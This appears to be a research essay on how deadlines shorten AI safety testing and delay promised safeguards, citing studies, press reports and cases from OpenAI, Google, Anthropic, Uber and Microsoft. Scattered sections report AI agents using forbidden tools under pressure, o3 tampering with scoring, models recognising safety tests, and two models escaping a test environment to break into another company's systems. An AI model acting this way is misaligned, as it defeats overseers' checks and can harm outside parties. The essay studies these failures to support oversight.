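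Kuutila and colleagues examined 5,414 sources on time pressure in software work and selected 102 papers. Most of the high-quality studies found that pressure raised productivity and lowered quality. Researchers most often identified its effects in quality assurance, which includes testing. The pressure usually came from errors in cost estimates. Its effect also depended on people's knowledge. In accounting, for example, professionals performed better under time pressure while students performed worse.

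Basten reviewed 13 studies and found inconsistent results, partly because researchers define time pressure in different ways. He cites evidence that testers under pressure find more defects per hour. Testers given one week instead of four should therefore find more than a quarter of the defects they would have found in four weeks, especially if they start with the most important tests. But they will probably find fewer in total, and they can't hurry some tests, such as a trial of how far novices get with a model's help.

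In *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time* (2009), Ning Nan and Donald Harter expected a U-shaped relationship, with projects taking the least time and effort under moderate pressure. In records from a large technology firm, they found this relationship for budget pressure but no significant one for schedule pressure. They suggested that clients' involvement in the projects might have cancelled out the benefits of schedule pressure.

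An earlier study, *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development* (Nan, Harter and Thomas, 2003), did find a U-shaped relationship between schedule pressure and project duration. It measured pressure as the percentage by which managers cut a team's own estimate of how long a project would take. Projects finished fastest when managers cut the estimate by 55%, and pressure had no significant effect on quality. The testers in the 16-week plan face a cut of 75% by this measure, although the study covered whole projects, not just their final stage.

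The sample was small, and all the data came from one firm between 1984 and 1994. The result on quality is especially weak because Nan and colleagues measured quality as lines of code per defect found in the last rounds of testing. If pressure also shortened the testing, testers would have found fewer defects, making the software look better than it was.

### AI agents under pressure

AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, now do much of the engineering at AI companies. Agents have no careers to protect, but they may still cut corners to finish a task.

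*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on twelve AI models in simulated jobs involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and agents' ability to spread or preserve themselves. The researchers gave each agent a task and two tools for completing it, one safe and one forbidden, and warned it what harm the forbidden tool would do. The safe tool always returned an error, so the agent had to keep trying, give up or use the forbidden one. The researchers then sent up to twelve increasingly urgent messages, beginning with automated notices and ending with demands from senior executives. They combined 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tests.

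Without pressure, the agents used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios on average. With pressure, the average rose to 46.9%, with individual models ranging from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Time pressure alone produced an average of 46.4%, close to the figures for other kinds of pressure, such as financial losses or threats to replace the agent. The agents knew they were not allowed to use the tool, and said so in more than 99% of cases when asked directly.

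Pressure may not explain the whole increase, because each urgent message also gave the agent another round in which to break the rule while the safe tool was still failing. Sehwag and colleagues did not report a comparison using neutral messages over the same number of rounds. Developers have since replaced the models in the study.

A later experiment is closer to a launch decision. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) asked four AI models to decide whether to deploy a system in a field such as healthcare or fraud detection, and let them inspect safety evidence first. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling scored zero. The 900 scenarios varied the penalty for inspecting the evidence, how likely it was to reveal a problem, how serious the problem would be, and how the evidence was presented.

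Tafveez also ran a smaller test on 50 scenarios to isolate the effect of charging points for inspection. All four models always inspected the evidence when doing so was free and created no further duties. A charge of 60 points sharply reduced inspection.

| AI model | Inspected, main experiment | Inspected, free evidence | Inspected, evidence costing 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 100% | 72% |
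| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 100% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 100% | 33% |
| o3 | 48% | 100% | 18% |

The smaller test included scenarios in which models had already tended not to look, so its percentages overstate how often cost would keep them from looking in general.

Skipping an inspection that uses up 60 points can give a higher expected score. If any problem would make the launch fail, finding it in time saves 150 points, so inspecting raises the expected score only when the chance of a problem is above 40%. But that chance had little effect on how often the models inspected. Raising it from 10% to 70% increased inspection by at most 21 percentage points, even though the models compared expected gains and losses in nearly all their explanations. The severity of likely problems had a much larger effect. For example, o3 inspected in 15% of scenarios when likely problems were negligible and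 in 89% when they were severe.

Models that looked at the evidence halted the launch in 88% to 100% of the cases that called for it. The experiment tested single decisions with stated costs and payoffs, so agents may behave differently in longer, messier work. Still, when Tafveez removed the cost of looking in cases where a model had skipped the evidence, the model chose to look at it at least 91% of the time. A company can do much the same by running safety checks automatically and paying for them from a separate budget, so that an agent doesn't have to choose between checking safety and finishing its task.

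## Testing time cut before launch

The available evidence suggests that AI developers are testing each model for less time as they release models more often, as we would expect if fixed launch dates shorten whatever work comes last. Most of this evidence concerns OpenAI and comes from anonymous sources. The reported times also cover different kinds of testing, so it is easier to tell that testing time has fallen than by how much.

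### GPT-4 and GPT-4o

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card* says that the company began recruiting outside experts that August to look for dangers, and that it worked with more than 50, in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear risk. They tested early versions, OpenAI added safeguards, and testing resumed on the improved model. After testing several similar versions, OpenAI's staff looked for flaws in the launch version on 10 March, four days before release.

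The usual figure of six months of testing for GPT-4 comes from people familiar with the process who spoke to the Financial Times in April 2025, for an article reproduced in *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025). But Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, said the company had spent about six months after pretraining on making GPT-4 both safer and easier to use (Fortune, 2023). Some of that time therefore went into improving the product rather than testing it.

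GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the framework's tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, according to three people who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. The testers did the work in a week, despite complaints from employees. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party.

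That week covered only the company's own tests for catastrophic risks. GPT-4o's outside red-teamers worked for several months, but on earlier snapshots of the model. The two accounts are compatible, because outsiders could test unfinished versions while the internal team waited for a nearly finished one.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. She added that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A member of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said one week was enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed".

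He said the team had rehearsed the tests in the weeks before launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results. In April, the company's leaders had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

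These details support part of OpenAI's denial. The Post did not report that the team skipped any planned test, and employees expected the model to pass. The fallback plan also meant that a bad result could change which model OpenAI launched, even if the date stayed fixed. But a week just long enough for the planned tests leaves no time to investigate a strange result, and the advisory group had to judge the evidence in a hurry. The preparedness team member said the team's view afterwards was "Let's not do it again", and Held said the company had committed to allowing more time in future.

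### The dispute over o3

Eleven months after GPT-4o's launch, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the testing had become less thorough. Staff and outside groups had recently been given only days for their evaluations. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a new reasoning model that OpenAI aimed to release as early as the following week. The report spread widely, but *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) and other journalists' summaries added no independent sources.

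At least one outside group, METR, had longer. Its evaluation spanned 15 days, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*. In that time, METR found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of its attempts at tasks. On one task, which asked it to make code run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs.

METR was working with earlier checkpoints, or snapshots. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the Financial Times that it was bad practice to release a model different from the one evaluated. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched. It also said it had run a final round of automated tests on the versions it intended to release and had given outside assessors access to both early checkpoints and launch candidates.

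So OpenAI did test the final version. An automated recheck is good for detecting whether a late change has made the model worse on a known test. It is less useful for finding a new ability that the change has introduced and nobody has written a test for. Outside experts need time with the final version to find that.

OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning its models (training them further on specialised material such as virology data) to find out how dangerous a determined person could make them. The Financial Times also reported that the company had done this only in a limited way, using an older and less capable model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* noted that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini, a newer model, included such a result only for GPT-4o. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the original commitment and said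 the public deserved to know if the company wasn't keeping it.

Such tests are expensive because they require outside experts, new data sets, engineers and computing power. OpenAI said there was no agreed way to run them and that it was confident its methods were the best it could do. For o3, it did train a "helpful-only" version that would answer harmful requests. Testing that version can reveal dangerous knowledge the model's refusals would normally hide, but it does not show what the model could do after training on specialist data.

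### Outside testers since 2025

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has given external evaluators little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) found that they had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and again with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's evaluators were the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception.

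In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Axios did not say how many testers reported this or name the companies involved, so this is weaker evidence than the earlier reports about particular models. Several groups also often had to share one connection to the model, and they quickly reached its usage cap.

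Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give evaluators access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. This may discourage testers from complaining under their own names. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company provided early checkpoints and, where necessary, versions with fewer safeguards, and that it never made payment depend on the results. The company did not promise a minimum testing period, and it requires outside testers to submit their work for approval before publishing it.

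The figures in these reports measure different things, so they do not show that OpenAI cut testing from six months to less than a week. The six months for GPT-4 included repairs and product improvements. The week for GPT-4o covered one set of internal tests, and the figures for o3 and for 2026 apply to only some testers. A modest update to a familiar model may also need less testing than the first model of its kind. Still, for more than two years, testers and former staff have complained about shorter testing windows, and a member of OpenAI's preparedness team conceded that the GPT-4o tests were squeezed.

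### What testers do with more time

Charnock and colleagues conclude that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. Such evaluators can try basic attacks and run public benchmarks, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed.

New tests matter most when a model has new abilities. For example, a set of questions about laboratory procedures does not measure whether an AI agent can order materials and plan an experiment over several days. Testers have to design a task that does, find experts to check it, and measure how well people perform on it.

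Evaluators also need time for elicitation, which means getting the best performance they can from a model. They try different instructions, give the model tools, and write software that lets it keep notes and recover from mistakes. A model that fails a hacking task may pass it a few days later with better tools. METR found that OpenAI's o1-preview did not outperform the best public model METR had evaluated, but said it could not confidently put an upper limit on o1-preview's abilities.

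A model can fail a test because the test is broken. If a server crashes during a hacking exercise, the model will get the same zero as a model that doesn't know how to hack. To tell the difference, an evaluator has to read the records of individual attempts, repair the exercise and run it again. Repeated runs also help detect abilities that a model shows only occasionally. A model that succeeds once in every 20 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row.

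Finally, testers need to check the version the company will release. If the developer adds a safeguard after an early test, someone should find out whether it works and whether it causes new problems.

More access won't help evaluators who lack the staff to use it. When METR tested several models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, it spent only about one workday on elicitation for each, and warned that a different set-up might draw out much stronger performance. These models were already public, so METR was not working to a launch deadline.

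### The 20-day benchmark

The European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" outside access to models. Charnock and colleagues report that this means at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, for most model evaluations. The windows for the two Claude models were about a quarter of that minimum, and METR's 15 days with o3, if they were calendar days, were a little over half.

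Charnock and colleagues found no leading AI company that appeared to have given external evaluators more than 20 business days. They relied on public information and evidently did not count the outside red-teamers who had months to test GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

They also give reasons for shorter windows. Supervising outside evaluators takes employees away from other work, and a long evaluation can delay a release. A short evaluation is easier to schedule and can still give governments and customers some confidence that a model has not crossed a dangerous threshold. The model may also change considerably over 20 business days, leaving evaluators with a thorough assessment of an outdated version.

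A company can partly make up for a short testing window by giving evaluators more information or deeper access. For example, if evaluators can see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word or part of a word, and not only its final choice, they can reach a precise estimate with fewer attempts. But Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators typically need more time to use extra access, and are unlikely to get through a large amount of extra information in a few days.

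The model keeps changing before launch, which is a good reason to split the testing period. Evaluators could spend three weeks with an early version, then one week checking the launch candidate. Cutting the whole period to one week would give them a more recent model but too little time for most of the slower work.

### An illustration of the chance of finding a flaw

Suppose that a model has a particular dangerous flaw, and that one team of testers would take 60 days to find it on average. Suppose also that the team is equally likely to find it on any day, if it hasn't already done so. The probability that the team finds the flaw within *t* days is then

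1 − *e*^(−*t*/60),

where *e* is about 2.718. The result is 11% for 7 days, 37% for 28 days and 95% for 180 days. If the model had ten such flaws, the team would find about one of them in a week and between three and four in four weeks.

The 60 days is assumed rather than measured, though it isn't absurd. A GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The time needed to find a flaw varies widely, from a single morning to more than a year.

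More teams can make up for less time. If *n* teams search independently and at the same speed, the probability becomes 1 − *e*^(−*n* × *t*/60). Four teams working for a week therefore have the same 37% chance as one team working for four weeks. Reaching 95% in a week would take about 26 teams.

This arithmetic holds only if every team can start searching immediately. If each team needs five days to set up its tests, a one-week window leaves two days for the search, so adding teams helps much less.

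| Testing arrangement | 7 days | 28 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team, no set-up time | 11% | 37% | 95% |
| Four teams, no set-up time | 37% | 85% | Over 99% |
| One team, five days of set-up | 3% | 32% | 95% |
| Four teams, five days of set-up each | 12% | 78% | Over 99% |

If each team needs time to set up, four teams working for one week have a 12% chance of finding the flaw, compared with 32% for one team working for four weeks. A company could reduce this disadvantage by giving testers the technical details and a practice version in advance, so they can rehearse as OpenAI's preparedness team did before it received GPT-4o.

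Parallel teams also have to test different things. If all four run the same public benchmark, the last three add almost nothing. If they share one connection with a usage cap, as some of the testers who spoke to Axios did, four teams may do little more work than one.

### Can automation replace the lost time?

OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and quicker. This is plausible, because a computer can run and grade thousands of tests overnight. In the illustration, a team that worked ten times as fast would have a 69% chance of finding the flaw in a week, instead of 11%.

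There is now some evidence that automated tests can also be better than older ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a method called Deployment Simulation. OpenAI's researchers took real, anonymised conversations with an earlier model, removed the model's last response and had the new model write a replacement. They counted how often the replacements contained banned content, deception or other misbehaviour.

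The researchers applied the method to four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 categories of misbehaviour. When the rate in a category changed significantly between successive models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Standard tests were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. The researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before they could see any post-release data, which makes that result more convincing than the other three, which they worked out afterwards.

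One reason for the improvement may be that models can recognise ordinary safety tests. When asked, a model identified them as tests at least 98.9% of the time. Longer testing alone would not solve this problem, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could keep doing so through six months of testing.

Deployment Simulation is best suited to measuring behavior that occurs regularly in ordinary conversations. Few of those conversations come from a skilled attacker or someone trying to build a weapon, and rewriting a single response is very different from letting an agent work on a computer for a day. Its evidence came too late to justify the short testing windows for o3, since the conversations date from August 2025 onwards. At the time, OpenAI could cite automated tests that it ran throughout o3's training and again before launch. Those tests would have saved its own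 staff time, but they gave no extra days to an outside group that was still designing its tests.

### Anthropic's late evaluations

Anthropic's only published slip in testing times from this period is much smaller, and it was a delay rather than a cut. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic reported that its first review of how well it had followed its own framework found one set of evaluations completed three days late. The company said it had used the extra days to improve the tests and that the delay posed minimal risk.

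If that account is right, Anthropic technically violated its policy but did more testing than it would have if it had kept to the schedule. Someone who checked only whether testing was on time would count this as a failure and the GPT-4o tests as a success.

The same review found a problem that mattered more in principle. Some tests omitted standard techniques that might have slightly improved the models' performance, such as having them reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Omitting these techniques can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic said its models were far enough below the thresholds that this did not affect the outcome, but the same mistake could matter for a model close to a threshold.

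Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility in its policy and better tracking of whether it was complying. Better tracking would help outsiders as well as the company if Anthropic kept publishing the results. The effect of more flexibility is harder to judge, because it could keep staff from rushing a useful test to meet an arbitrary date, but it could also allow a more serious delay later.

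### Moving tests into training

Even a long testing period just before launch may come too late to prevent harm. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, argued in July 2026 that public release was no longer the important barrier, because a capable and misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal testing. That month, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped an internal test environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026).

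Testing during training also reduces the pressure from the launch date because it gives the developer more time to fix the problems evaluators find. After evaluating o3, METR said that outsiders can give only limited assurances about safety by testing a fully trained model.

Developers have begun testing models throughout development. OpenAI tested o3 throughout its training, and Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that companies were investing in evaluations for this purpose. Most of this testing takes place inside the companies. Outsiders would need access to unfinished models and internal systems to do it, so *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside developers' offices.

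A developer that tests earlier has to repeat the important tests after each round of further training. It also has to contain the model from the first test onwards, because evaluators looking for dangerous abilities may give the model tools and remove some of its safeguards. Chan told Axios that earlier tests, tighter containment and monitoring would all help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

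## Promised safeguards and resources that were cut or postponed

If a company publicly announced a safeguard, its absence is easier to trace than a shortened test. The company may drop the safeguard, reduce it or deliver it late. Promises of staff or computing power can fail in the same ways, but outsiders have more trouble noticing because the company uses those resources internally.

### OpenAI's 20% compute pledge

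In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute is the processing power of the chips that train and run AI models.

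OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. It folded the team into its broader research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024).

Days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Six people familiar with the team's work told him that it got far less in the company's quarterly budgets, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team did publish a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

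Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Five sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share of compute. Another source said the problems had existed from the beginning, which would mean the boardroom dispute can't fully explain them.

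Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and described a plan that emphasized testing models under development over theories about controlling future ones. That emphasis could justify moving compute to other safety work, but they did not give it as the reason managers had refused the team's requests.

### 20% of what, and by when?

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or almost nothing until the fourth year.

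The difference is large. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and its total capacity then doubled every year, giving 1,500 units over four years. (These figures are only illustrative.)

| Reading of the pledge | Units in year 1 | Units over four years | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of July 2023 capacity every year | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
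| 5% of July 2023 capacity every year | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 1% of July 2023 capacity for three years, then 17% | 1 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20% of total capacity every year | 20 | 300 | 20% |

On the third reading, OpenAI could have kept the pledge while giving the team less than one unit in its ten months. Even on the first reading, the pledge would have required only about a twentieth of the company's compute over the period, because it covered only chips OpenAI already had or had ordered.

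It was also unclear which work counted toward the pledge. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage it was spending. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that OpenAI promised in its reply to keep its pledge of 20% for safety research "over multiple years". OpenAI said it had always meant the pledge to cover safety work across the company, but gave no figure for the compute used so far.

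Altman then described the pledge as at least 20% of "the computing resources" for "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post that Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* reproduces. This wording no longer limits the pledge to compute secured by July 2023, so taken literally it promises much more compute. But it also broadens the purpose from superintelligence research to any safety effort, which could include filters for existing products.

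The 20% figure came up again in August 2026, when OpenAI said new safety monitoring added about that much to its compute costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That compute is used to monitor models rather than to research how to control superintelligence, though Altman's wording is broad enough to include monitoring.

The Superalignment team therefore got much less than it had reason to expect. OpenAI as a whole has until July 2027 to keep the pledge, but outsiders can't check whether it does unless the company publishes an amount of compute, a list of the work that counts, and regular progress reports.

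### Media Manager

In May 2024 OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let artists, writers and other rights holders identify their work and specify whether the company could train AI on it. OpenAI's *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) sets a goal "to have the tool in place by 2025".

OpenAI missed its deadline for the opt-out tool it had promised photographers. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025) reported that the company had last mentioned the tool in August 2024, when a spokesperson said it was still in development. A former employee told the news site TechCrunch, "I don't remember anyone working on it." One person's recollection doesn't prove that nobody was working on the tool, but it suggests the tool was a low priority.

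The tool would also have been hard to build. OpenAI said from the start that the tool would need new research to recognise copyrighted text, images, audio and video from many sources. An intellectual property lawyer told TechCrunch that even YouTube and TikTok struggle to identify copyrighted material, and that a tool like this would have to comply with laws that vary by country and keep changing.

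Many critics objected to the plan for Media Manager itself, and delivering it on time would not have resolved their objections. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works*, described an immediate backlash, including from a musician who objected that the offer did not address material OpenAI had already collected. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner for creators' rights, predicted that most creators would never hear of the tool but that people would use it to defend training on their work. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) adds that rights holders can't find every copy of their work online, and that opting out has no effect on a model already trained on that work.

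In October 2025, owners who wanted to keep their characters out of Sora, OpenAI's video app, still had to file a separate request for each character or video, according to *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025). These requests applied to the videos Sora produced, not to its training data.

A year later, in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* (30 October 2026), OpenAI promised to honour a shared signal in robots.txt, a file that gives instructions to a website's automated visitors. The signal will let website owners state one preference about AI training for several AI companies at once. OpenAI plans to implement it "in the coming months".

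The announcement does not mention Media Manager, and the signal does not replace it. In 2024, OpenAI called website controls "incomplete solutions" because many creators don't control the sites where their work appears. Nearly two years after the deadline, the company appears to have dropped Media Manager in favour of a narrower tool.

### The text watermark

OpenAI built a way to mark AI-written text but did not release it. Its commitment to the White House to mark AI-generated content covered only audio and images.

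A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In one common design, a secret rule divides the possible next words into two halves, and the model slightly favours one half. In ordinary text, about 50% of the words come from the favoured half by chance. If the watermark raises this to 60%, a 400-word essay will contain about 240 favoured words instead of 200, a difference of four standard deviations, which would almost never happen by chance. A 25-word message would contain about 15 instead of 12 or 13, which could easily happen by chance.

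The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI's watermark had been ready for about a year. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," said a person familiar with the project, quoted in *Watermarking AI output, again*. In a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide favoured an AI detection tool by four to one, according to the Journal's report as quoted by Willison (2024). However, Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans* notes that almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark.

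OpenAI gave other reasons in an August 2024 update to its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It said it had put audio and images first because people widely considered them riskier. It also said that users could defeat the text watermark by translating the text or having another model reword it, and that the watermark might stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language.

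These drawbacks are real, but a watermark that determined students could remove would still catch careless ones, so evasion alone does not explain why OpenAI held it back. The risk of losing users is another plausible reason, though it isn't clear how much weight the company gave it.

Search Engine Journal described the plan as abandoned, although OpenAI had said it was still considering the method. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes watermarks for images in May 2026 and for audio in July. On 5 October, OpenAI said it was extending the work to text, but only in the European Union, to comply with the EU's AI Act. This was about three years after the first method for marking text was ready.

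### Uber's disabled braking

Safeguards can also make a product less pleasant to use or demonstrate. Uber switched off one such safeguard, with fatal consequences, though it had never publicly promised to keep it.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car was a modified Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking. Uber turned that system off whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere.

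Uber had also limited emergency braking in its own software. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, the software waited one second after detecting an emergency, in case of a false alarm. If the car could no longer avoid a collision, the software slowed it gradually and sounded a warning instead of braking as hard as possible. Uber wanted to prevent sudden, unnecessary manoeuvres and relied on the driver to step in.

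The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The NTSB's 2019 final report gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. When Volvo simulated the crash with its own braking switched on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

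The evidence about deadlines comes from journalists. Soon after the crash, the New York Times reported that Uber's self-driving unit had been preparing for an April visit by the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. Business Insider later reported, citing employees, that managers had wanted a smoother ride for his demonstration. The NTSB did not list the demonstration as a cause. It is well established that Uber accepted weaker braking to avoid false alarms, but less certain that the approaching demonstration influenced the decision.

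Uber later changed its radar so that Volvo's braking could stay on during tests. Its engineers could evidently have solved the interference problem before the crash.

### Microsoft Recall

In May 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. Later that month, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that would save an image of the user's screen every few seconds and make the images searchable. The company planned to release Recall on 18 June with a new line of computers.

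Security researchers who tried early versions found that Recall stored text from its screenshots in a database that malware on the user's account could read. On 7 June Microsoft said it would leave Recall off unless users chose to turn it on, and would require them to prove their identity before searching. On 13 June it withdrew the feature for further testing, and the computers went on sale without it five days later, as scheduled.

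Microsoft made Recall generally available in April 2025, ten months late. The new version encrypted the images, processed them in a protected part of the computer's memory and tried to filter out passwords and card numbers. Users could also remove Recall completely.

Despite these changes, in May 2025 the messaging app Signal blocked Recall from capturing its users' chats on Windows. A person who turns on Recall may also save messages from people who never agreed to it, and stronger encryption doesn't give those people a choice.

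Microsoft kept an unsafe version from reaching most customers, but it had planned to ship that version until outsiders examined it. Its internal checks therefore either missed the problem or did not stop the launch.

### Features held back for safety

A company can also postpone a feature to leave time for safety work. OpenAI's spokesperson said it did this with some of GPT-4o's multimedia features, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024). She did not name the features, but the history of the model's new voice mode fits her account. OpenAI demonstrated it in May 2024 and planned to give some paying users access within weeks. In June it postponed this by a month, saying it was improving the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content. It also said it was preparing its computers to serve millions of people, so safety was only one reason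 for the delay. A small group got access in late July, and most paying users got it in September. OpenAI could launch the text version on time while it worked on voice, much as Microsoft could sell computers without Recall.

OpenAI also had mixed motives in a more recent case. It planned an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica, but postponed it in March 2026 to work on features that mattered to more users. It then shelved the plan indefinitely, saying it wanted long-term research on how sexual conversations with AI affect people, according to Blaze Media's *Sexting with chatbots is too far, OpenAI decides* (2026), which cites a Financial Times report. Staff and investors had also objected, and the company reportedly expected little commercial benefit, which makes it easier to wait for evidence.

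### Why the cases cannot give a failure rate

In most of these cases, the product could run without the safeguard or the research, neither of which was a condition of launch. Several of the improvements followed outside pressure: Uber restored Volvo's braking after a death, Microsoft rebuilt Recall after public criticism, and OpenAI began marking text when European law required it.

The cases don't show how often companies break their promises, because journalists are more likely to report a broken promise than a kept one. Suppose companies make 100 promises and break 10. If journalists report eight of the broken promises and four of the 90 kept ones, two thirds of the reported promises will be broken ones, although the true failure rate is 10%.

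Known cases can also undercount broken promises. Without Leike's posts and Kahn's sources, outsiders might never have learned that the Superalignment team was short of chips, and other teams may have had similar shortages that nobody disclosed. To estimate how often companies break such promises, researchers would need to list the promises as they are made and track each one to its deadline. Even then, they would have to decide how to count a promise like the 20% pledge, which OpenAI worded so loosely that its own staff couldn't tell what it required.

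## Models released before their safety reports

A model works without a system card, so a developer in a hurry can easily leave the card until after launch. In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI each released a major model weeks before publishing its card, and OpenAI released another model without a card.

A business can use a safety report published on launch day to decide whether to build on the model, and a security team can use it to find out whether attackers have gained a better tool. If the report comes three weeks later, the business may already have signed a contract and attackers will have had time to practise. A launch-day report usually can't change the decision to release, but a company that has to publish one must finish and write up its tests first. If the company publishes later, outsiders can't tell what it knew at launch. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*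 complained in March 2025 that they can't even be sure the company tested the model.

Late reports still have some use. The developer of a hosted model can fix problems that readers point out, and extra time may make the report more accurate.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google had been among the first to propose model cards, in 2019, but it released this model without one. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote that the company appeared to have broken the White House commitments, a G7 code of conduct from October 2023, and the Seoul commitments. A spokesperson told them on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

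Google mainly defended the release by calling it "experimental", according to a summary of TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). That defence could not apply to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already generally available and also had no model card.

The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. Much of it covered training data, hardware and benchmark scores. Google reported safety results from five automated tests, but only as changes from an older model. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke Google's content rules in text 3.6 percentage points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google named excessive refusals and a "preachy" tone as the main safety limitations. It listed tests for dangerous capabilities among its evaluations but gave no results, and said a report on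 them was "coming soon".

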